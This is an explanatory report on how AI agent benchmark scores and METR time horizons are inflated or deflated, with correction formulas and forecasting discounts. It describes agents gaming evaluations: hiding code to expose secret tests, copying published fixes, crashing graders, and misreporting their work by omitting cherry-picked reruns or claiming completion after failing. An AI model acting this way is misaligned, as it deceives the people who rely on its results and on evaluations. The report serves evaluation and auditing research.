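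Equal doublings may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On suite 1.1, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so much of the measured growth between those models was in the range where horizons are easiest to lengthen. Beyond 30 minutes, METR's assumption roughly holds, which makes later growth easier to interpret.

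### Estimates near the top of the suite

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it cannot. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the month-old suite as nearly saturated, meaning that METR was running out of tasks that models could not do. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted David Rein of METR warning about the wide interval around the estimate for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

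A forecaster who dismissed METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 because of its wide interval would have missed a real change. In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the number literally but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

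Reward hacking then made the problem far worse. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some intermediate submissions, the model hid code that would reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

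| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The same runs therefore support a horizon of either a day and a half of work or more than six working weeks. At the upper end of the middle interval, the horizon would be more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors and fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement.

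A simplified example shows why the scoring rule has such a large effect. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 45% on 16-hour tasks, the only longer ones in the suite. The formula then gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If reviewers accept enough disputed runs to raise the 45% to 65%, the horizon becomes about 150 hours. No task in the suite is that long, so the estimate extends a shallow curve far beyond the data.

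The effect is much smaller for a model whose time horizon falls in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. Suppose a weaker model completes 90% of four-minute tasks, 45% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. If the scoring rule raises its success on the one-hour tasks by the same 20 points, to 65%, its horizon increases from roughly 50 minutes to 90 minutes. The curve doesn't move far because the model still fails most of the 16-hour tasks.

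METR's real suite has the same weakness, since it contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. Each run matters most on the long tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes apparently successful runs on the longest ones in which agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

Excluding GPT-5.6 Sol's disputed runs left METR with no results on several informative long tasks. The remaining runs may also favour tasks that the model finds easy, as in Dreadnode's audit. Counting the disputed runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, since in Cursor's rerun Opus 4.8 solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

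That makes 11.3 hours the most conservative of the three estimates, but the true figure could be lower because the reviewers may have missed some cheating. To find out what the model could do without the shortcuts, METR would need to close the loopholes and rerun the disputed tasks. If the model then completed most of them without cheating, the horizon would again exceed what the suite can measure, and METR would need longer tasks.

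METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change the horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new suite on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks, along with more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

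*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). That is faster than the 131 days METR calculated in January for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days for models since 2024.

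The new figures are broadly consistent with the old ones. A horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 40 hours about six months later. The agreement is loose because the two suites contain different tasks and the February figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Longer tasks address the main weakness of suite 1.1, whose longest task was shorter than a 40-hour horizon. But they make METR more dependent on estimated human times, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out across a large suite, but a general tendency to overestimate would not. A systematic error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered would turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours, depending on its direction.

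Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm. METR's earlier suites used tasks with clear, automatically checkable goals, so a doubling time based on them describes progress where training is most effective. The poor results on judgment do not invalidate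 those horizons, but a forecaster who applies the same doubling time to all research assumes that judgment improves just as quickly.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models struggled with them, but he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. On open-ended tasks, a researcher decides whether the agent's work is useful, so the agent cannot pass by finding a hidden test file. However, the score then depends on that researcher's standards, and METR cannot easily repeat the grading over a thousand runs.

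## Comparisons with real work

People who would have to use an agent's work often reject results that an automatic grader accepts. Several studies have compared the two judgments, mostly in programming and AI research.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) was an early comparison, covering 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR picked one run per task at random, scored it with tests, and then judged by hand whether a project could merge the code (add it to the main codebase) without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't easily usable as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and the study covered only one model.

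For its March 2026 merge study, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged.

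METR used that 68% as a baseline for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

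The adjustment is based on only 47 human fixes, so chance alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When it checked 31 such patches on 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work, a far smaller share than the 23% of tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict. If their figure is closer to the truth, the gap is smaller than METR reported.

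The maintainers' merge rate also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference is too uncertain to rely on in a forecast, because it shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not hold for late-2026 models either.

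The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept.

### Epoch AI's own work

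Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its employees do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

In an October round of testing, Epoch gave AI models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing what they would require of a human colleague, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

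Hong and colleagues still count these tasks as failures, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. The same work would have scored zero under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule. The models may have met the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean that they did about two thirds of the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but made a chart so crammed with information that it was hard to read.

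The rubric scores do not separate GPT-6 Astra from Fable 5.1, but the benchmark index does, with scores of 166 and 164 respectively (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Such an index is useful for ranking models, but no point on its scale marks the level at which an employer could stop checking the work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar conclusion about three benchmarks of digital work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

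Epoch's result also depends on which tasks stay in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can already do, it could keep finding that no model meets its standard even as AI takes over more of its work. In that case, the number of tasks removed would measure progress better than the average score on the remaining ones.

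### Agents as AI researchers

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume that AI will soon do AI research on its own. Owen and Bye (October 2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

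By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. But the method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from outside the permitted scope. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded that part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The agents' own write-ups gave a much better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score, just as reporting the best of several equal configurations raises a benchmark score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both models also described methods as new when their reasoning showed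 that they had drawn on existing work. A company using such an agent would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

Newer models scored higher, but they had probably been exposed to SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it, so contamination affected this test too. Even with the full paper, Fable 5 could not match the original result, which suggests that implementing an idea was hard, as well as coming up with one. This evidence all concerns one technique, so it is a weak guide to how the models would do on other research problems.

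*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on more open-ended questions, the central ones from two papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

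The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments, but their research decisions were much worse. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and concluded that no method of that general kind would work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the same approach.

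Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when experiments failed to support them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. A transcript audit would therefore have found little to correct, but neither paper made substantial progress on its question.

Two papers are too few to estimate a general success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in almost all the same ways when the researchers gave it one of the questions in a different harness.

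Users cannot rely on an agent to report that it has failed. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

### Evidence that newer models help

Higher benchmark scores can still reflect real improvements. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which further trains an existing model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

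Because the pilot used random assignment and gave everyone the same task, better workers or easier problems are less likely to explain this difference. But it used only one task, and running time is a target that a program can check. The gain could be smaller on tasks that need judgment, where Kinniment and colleagues found models much weaker. The pilot also compared two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

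METR has found it increasingly hard to compare developers' work with and without AI. Its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. In a larger experiment that began that August, more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that this probably made the estimated benefit too low. Some of the remaining developers also ran several agents at once, which made their recorded hours unreliable. Studies of real work can therefore underestimate a model, as benchmarks can.

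A model can also fail Epoch's standard and still save its user time. Epoch asked whether it could use the model's work without a person correcting it, while the people in METR's pilot could steer the model and fix its mistakes. Epoch's results therefore deserve more weight in forecasts of full automation, and experiments like METR's deserve more weight in forecasts of how fast researchers work.

### Counting the same failure twice

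The gap between test results and real work can remain after an auditor has corrected every wrong verdict, so it is not inflation. For example, a maintainer might reject a patch for poor style even though it fixes the bug. The pass was still valid, so the auditor would not lower the score.

Some failures count both as inflation from weak tests and as part of the gap between tests and maintainers. Suppose that an agent's patch for the SymPy task about the kernS crash stops the crash for the expression in the issue but not for similar ones. The task's new test tries only that expression, so the patch passes and adds 0.2 points to the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. An auditor with stronger tests would fail the patch and deduct 0.2 points as inflation. A maintainer would also reject it because it does not fix the underlying fault, which would add 0.2 points to the gap between tests and maintainers.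 Subtracting both corrections would remove 0.4 points for a patch that added only 0.2.

Across all of SWE-bench Verified, the mistake could make the discount up to 15 points too large. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS would lower the average score of the 30 best submissions from about 75% to 60%, and subtracting METR's 24-point gap as well would leave 36%. But if the maintainers would also have rejected every patch that the stronger tests reject, those 15 points are already part of the 24, and the result should be 51%. The two projects examined different models, so neither 36% nor 51% is a good estimate for any one model.

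Copied answers overlap much less with METR's gap. If an agent finds the project's published fix and submits it, an auditor may disallow the pass, but a maintainer who sees only the code would probably accept it, since the project has already merged the same fix. METR's gap would then not reflect the copying, and a forecaster who wants to know how the model handles new bugs would need to deduct the copied pass separately.

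An evaluator can avoid counting any failure twice by auditing the passes first and sending only the valid ones to the maintainers. Suppose that a model's patches pass on 80 of 100 tasks, the auditor disallows 10, and the maintainers reject 22 of the other 70. That leaves 48 patches that are both valid and acceptable. If the maintainers had instead reviewed all 80 and rejected 30, including eight that the auditor also disallowed, subtracting both totals from 80 would have given 40, because those eight would have been counted twice.

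## How large the corrections are

Documented corrections to agent scores range from a 21-percentage-point cut to a 53-point rise. The table lists the main cases with both a headline and a corrected score. IQuest-Coder-V1's developer had tested it on outdated copies of SWE-bench Verified that still contained later code changes, according to AICYBR's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The developer reran the model on the official copies, and the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the lower score.

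| Benchmark | Model | Headline (%) | Corrected (%) | Inflation (points) | Share of headline | Source of error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 | 28% | Access to published fixes | Rerun by Jain |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 | 16% | Access to published fixes | Rerun by Jain |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 | 10% | Access to published fixes | Rerun by Jain |
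| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.4% | Access to published fixes | Rerun by Jain |
| SWE-bench Verified | IQuest-Coder-V1 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 5.2 | 6% | Fixes in version history | Rerun by the developer |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30 best submissions, average | about 75 | about 60 | 15 | 20% | Weak tests | Regrade with stronger tests |
| Cybench | 22 models, average | 41.5 | 26.1 | 15.4 | 37% | Cheating | Deletion of tainted passes |
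| Cybench | 22 models, average | 41.5 | 34.4 to 36.0 | 5.5 to 7.1 | 13% to 17% | Cheating | Rerun with cheating forbidden |
| BrowseComp | Claude Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62 | 82.07 | 0.55 | 0.7% | Leaked answers | Rerun of flagged questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30 best submissions, average | about 75 | 82 to 87 | −6.6 to −12 | −9% to −16% | Strict tests | Regrade with looser tests |
| τ-bench, 41 airline tasks | Nine models, average | 30 | 43 | −13 | −43% | Ungraded runs counted as failures | Regrade |
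| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 95 | −17 | −22% | Faulty grading | Regrade by hand |
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | −36 | −86% | Restrictive harness | Rerun in another harness |

The average inflation across these 13 rows is only about 1 point because large errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the average is useless as a correction for almost all of them. A forecaster needs to know which kinds of error could affect a particular score and how large each kind tends to be.

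### Ranges by source of error

Access to published fixes inflated scores on public coding tasks by between almost nothing and 21 points, or up to 28% of the headline score, but the largest figures are unusual. Across the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain reran on SWE-bench Multilingual, the median drop was just under 4 points, or about 5% of the headline score. On BrowseComp, leaked answers added less than 1 point. Cheating on Cybench added about 6 or 7 points on average, judging by the runs in which Kouremetis and colleagues forbade it.

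The effect of memorized answers is harder to measure, because no evaluator can rerun a model without what it memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants or agents. It gave them no credit for test questions that had leaked into their training data. Their average scores across 20 benchmark entries fell by 1.3, 1.5, 5.0 and 16.6 points, and the model with the highest average dropped to last place. The closest figure for agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found 31 suspicious passes that may have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

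Faulty graders produce large errors in both directions. False passes raised the leading scores by roughly 15 points on SWE-bench Verified and by more than 30 points on KernelBench and CVE-Bench. False fails lowered the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified by 7 to 12 points and Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 17.

Under-elicitation has lowered scores by as little as 0.3 points, the gain from a larger token budget in AISI's test on SWE-bench Pro, and by as much as 36 points, the gain from a different harness for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

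### Why deleting tainted passes overcorrects

The simplest correction after a transcript audit is to count every pass that involved a shortcut as a failure. This assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks without the shortcut, but reruns show that it usually would have passed. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, 63% of passes retrieved the fix. Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 32%, far below the 73.0% in Jain's rerun.

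Other reruns also confirmed only part of the loss that deletion implies:

| Case | Share of the deleted score that the rerun also removed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, multi-agent | 27% (3 of 11 questions) |
| The model that Dan and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Pro | 32% (114 of 351 passes) |
| 22 models on Cybench | 36% to 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, multi-agent | 55% (6 of 11 questions) |

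If an audit has counted tainted passes but nobody has rerun the model, a reasonable guess is that a quarter to a half of those passes would disappear in a rerun. For example, Kouremetis and colleagues cite an estimate that 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro came from the version history. Inflation from that route would then be about 5% to 13% of the headline score.

The corrected score usually lies between the score after deletion and the headline score, and a rerun gives the best estimate within that range. The score after deletion can be too high to serve as a lower limit if the auditor misses some shortcuts. Shao and colleagues checked HackDetect against 53 hand-labelled transcripts and found that it missed 9 of the 38 in which the agent copied from a source. The headline score can be too low to serve as an upper limit if the grader rejected valid work or the developer tested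 with too small a budget. A rerun can also score above the headline by chance, as may have happened with Opus 4.8 on Cybench.

In extreme cases, the floor gives almost no information about ability. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 3.66% after deletion. The second score is low because nearly all the problems had leaked, so the model may be able to solve more than 4% of such problems. To find out, an evaluator would have to write new ones of similar difficulty.

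Subtracting the share of runs that involved a leak is an even worse correction, because some of those runs failed anyway. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a BrowseComp run in which the search agent found a GitHub post correcting the benchmark's stored answer to its question. The grader still marked the run wrong, so the leak added nothing to the score.

### Correcting for grader error

A grader's mistakes can be corrected with a formula if an evaluator knows how often it makes them. Let s be the chance that a valid solution passes and f the chance that an invalid one passes. If t is the true rate of valid solutions, the observed pass rate is

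observed = t × s + (1 − t) × f

The first term counts valid solutions that pass and the second counts false passes. Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed − f)/(s − f)

The formula comes from a medical paper, Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models, using a sample with known correct labels to estimate s and f.

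Suppose a grader passes 10% of invalid solutions (f = 0.10) and 95% of valid ones (s = 0.95). An observed score of 50% then corrects to (0.50 − 0.10)/0.85, or 47%, while an observed 80% corrects to 82%. The weaker model's score is too high because it submits more invalid solutions, which gives the grader more chances to pass one by mistake. At a true rate of 47%, false passes add 5.3 percentage points and false fails remove 2.4. At a true rate of 82%, most solutions are valid, so false passes add only 1.8 points while false fails remove 4.1. The two errors cancel at a score of about 67%.

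This grader also makes the stronger model's lead look smaller than it is. The observed gap is 30 points, but the true gap is about 35, because the formula divides every difference by s − f, here 0.85. A forecaster using the raw scores would underestimate progress if the error rates are the same for both models.

Real error rates may be much higher than in this example. The two regrades of SWE-bench Verified in the first table give a rough estimate for leading agents. If 15 of their 75 points are false passes, then 60 are valid, and the loosened tests suggest that another 6.6 to 12 points of valid work failed. The true rate would be about 67% to 72%, with s between 0.83 and 0.90 and f between 0.45 and 0.54, so about half of these agents' invalid patches would pass. That is plausible for strong agents, whose wrong patches are often nearly right. However, the two projects may have studied different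 submissions, and both sets of revised tests also misgrade some patches.

The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because it divides by s − f. An error of 1 point in the observed score becomes an error of 1.2 points in the corrected score when s − f is 0.85, and 3.3 points when s − f is 0.3. If a grader passes valid and invalid work equally often, its scores give no information and the formula divides by zero.

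Error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology could produce a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore check a sample of each agent's work.

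Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* explains that a corrected rate below 0% or above 100% means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. For example, if an evaluator assumed that f was 0.10 and s was 0.75, an observed 80% would become 108%. Small samples often cause this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

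Evaluators can use the same formula to correct the cheating rate an auditor reports. HackDetect flagged 67.0% of the passing Frontier Science transcripts. In the hand-labelled sample, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Correcting for those errors would put the true cheating rate at about 84%. But because the sample had only 12 genuine solutions, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. With that uncertainty alone, the true cheating rate could be between 67% and 88%.

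### Which scores get audited

The known corrections are probably larger than the typical error, because auditors tend to start with scores that look suspicious and large corrections are more likely to be written up than small ones. For example, Jain's summary highlights falls of 9.1 and 7.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the median fall in the full results is about half as large. Jain reports figures for only three models on SWE-bench Pro, so readers can't tell whether the falls of 14 and 21 points there are typical.

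The choice of tasks or transcripts to audit has a similar effect. For example, the 59.4% fault rate OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. For five of their 15 benchmarks, Shao and colleagues audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious. They warn that the resulting rates, from 5.7% to 21.7%, do not estimate how common the problem is across those benchmarks.

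Selection doesn't always exaggerate the problem. OpenAI's filtered review of SWE-bench Pro implied that 23% to 25% of its tasks had faults other than weak tests. A contributor to the discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark and reports a similar share, with 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Selection can also understate the problem, because developers have a reason to publish audits that clear their own models. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no significant reward hacking after a review by a judge model and by people. The result is believable because Poolside had first removed the leaked version history, but a company that found serious cheating might have delayed its report or rerun the tests.

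A random audit would avoid most of this bias. The auditor would list every agent score that developers announced over, for example, six months, and choose some at random before reading any transcripts. For each chosen score, the auditor would review a random sample of passes and of failures, rerun the tasks with suspected shortcuts after closing the leaks, and publish the result whatever it was. Sampling the failures matters because an audit of passes alone can only lower a score.

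Auditing about 200 passes per score would give a useful interval. If 30% of them are tainted, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 points for 100 passes and 4.5 for 400. Shao and colleagues got similar precision from samples of about this size. For GPT-5.5, they estimated 65.0% from 283 passes, with an interval of 59.4% to 70.6%. On a headline score of 80%, a 6-point margin in the tainted share moves the corrected score by only 1 to 3 points, because most tainted passes remain passes when rerun. If an auditor finds no cheating in 100 passes, the true share of tainted passes could still be about 3%.

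Estimating a grader's error rates takes more work. With the example grader above, hand-checking 200 valid and 100 invalid solutions would determine a score of 80% to within about 3 points and a score of 50% to within about 4, not counting ordinary variation between runs. Smaller samples can mislead. METR's maintainers found valid work among the rejected patches on only 1 of 27 tasks, but with so few tasks the true share could be as high as 19%. Faults also cluster within projects, so 200 solutions from one codebase would give an evaluator less information than 200 from ten codebases.

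The number of scores matters more than the number of transcripts when estimating typical inflation across the industry. In the coding benchmark reruns described above, inflation has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the spread is similar elsewhere, 50 randomly chosen scores would be enough to estimate the average to within about 2 points.

### Provisional discounts

Until someone carries out such an audit, forecasters have to rely on judgment. The discounts below are inferences from the cases above, and no study has measured them. Each is a share of the headline score and covers only the shortcuts an agent finds during a run. "Sealed" means the agent cannot reach published solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such a set-up, which blocks network access and removes all version history after the date of the original issue.

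| Tasks | Access to answers | Transcripts reviewed | Central discount | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Open web or full version history | No | 10% | 0% to 30% |
| Public | Open web or full version history | Yes, with flagged tasks rerun | 3% | 0% to 8% |
| Public | Sealed | No | 2% | 0% to 10% |
| Public | Sealed | Yes | 1% | 0% to 3% |
| Private | No published answers | No | 2% | 0% to 10% |
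| Private | No published answers | Yes | 1% | 0% to 3% |

The first row is based on the reruns on SWE-bench and Cybench, where inflation ranged from under 1% to 28% of the headline score. The second row assumes that reviewers miss about a quarter of the shortcuts, as HackDetect did. If the developer deleted the flagged passes without rerunning those tasks, the published score is probably too low, and a forecaster should add back half to three quarters of the deleted passes.

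Sealed and private tests still need a discount because an agent can attack the grader or the test environment. In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the server, which would be about 10% of the score for a model that passes half its runs. But such cases seem uncommon. Shao and colleagues, most of whom work at or with Tencent, found misleading scores in only 3 of 981 transcripts from five internal test suites. Outsiders also cannot check the tasks in private tests. Ganhotra points out that Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have all announced scores on internal coding benchmarks. The low discounts for private tasks should apply only where an independent evaluator has examined the tasks.

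Scores on public tasks need a further discount for memorized answers, which neither sealing nor transcript review can reliably remove. An extra 3%, with a range of 0% to 8%, is consistent with the 31 suspicious passes on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on tasks written after the model's training cutoff don't need this discount.

A single discount can be badly wrong for a particular model. Taking 10% off Opus 4.8's headline score on SWE-bench Pro gives 78%, 5 points above its rerun score. The same discount gives 67% for Composer 2.5, 13 points too high. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Multilingual, it gives 71%, 4 points too low. The 10% figure is based partly on these cases, so the errors for new models could be larger.

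None of these discounts covers faulty grading or under-elicitation. Where nobody has measured a grader's error rates, widening the range in both directions is safer than lowering the score. An allowance of 8 points matches the larger of the net corrections estimated above for SWE-bench Verified. A headline of 80% on public coding tasks, with open web access and no transcript review, would then have a central estimate of 72% before any allowance for memory, and a range from 48% to 88%. For estimates of the most a model could do, the upper end should be higher still if the developer tested it with a small token budget or a weak harness.

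## What forecasting models should do with scores that may change

A forecaster who extrapolates METR's time horizons needs the current horizon and its growth rate. An error in the current horizon shifts every predicted date by the same amount, but an error in the growth rate shifts later dates more.

### Errors in level

Suppose the true horizon doubles every D months and every published horizon is k times too long. The published figures will then reach any given length too early, and the true horizon will reach it later by

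delay = D × log2(k)

Here log2(k) is the size of the error in doublings. The table applies the formula to four corrections from METR's work, first with the latest doubling time of 3.6 months and then with METR's long-run estimate of 196 days (6.4 months).

| Correction | k | Delay at 3.6 months (months) | Delay at 6.4 months (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cut, the most that fixing the fitting error removed | 1.25 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
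| 40% cut, Opus 4.6 on private tasks only | 1.67 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 56% cut, Opus 4.6 on private tasks and adjusted for errors in human times | 2.25 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from over 270 hours to 11.3 | 24 | 16.5 | 29.5 |

The fitting error shifted forecasts by about five weeks at most. A constant error shifts forecasts less when AI improves faster, because the true horizon reaches the reported one sooner.

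No standard discount can correct the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's (2026) two estimates differ by a factor of 24 depending on whether disputed runs count as successes or failures. A forecaster should treat the model as almost unmeasured and use other evidence to estimate its capabilities.

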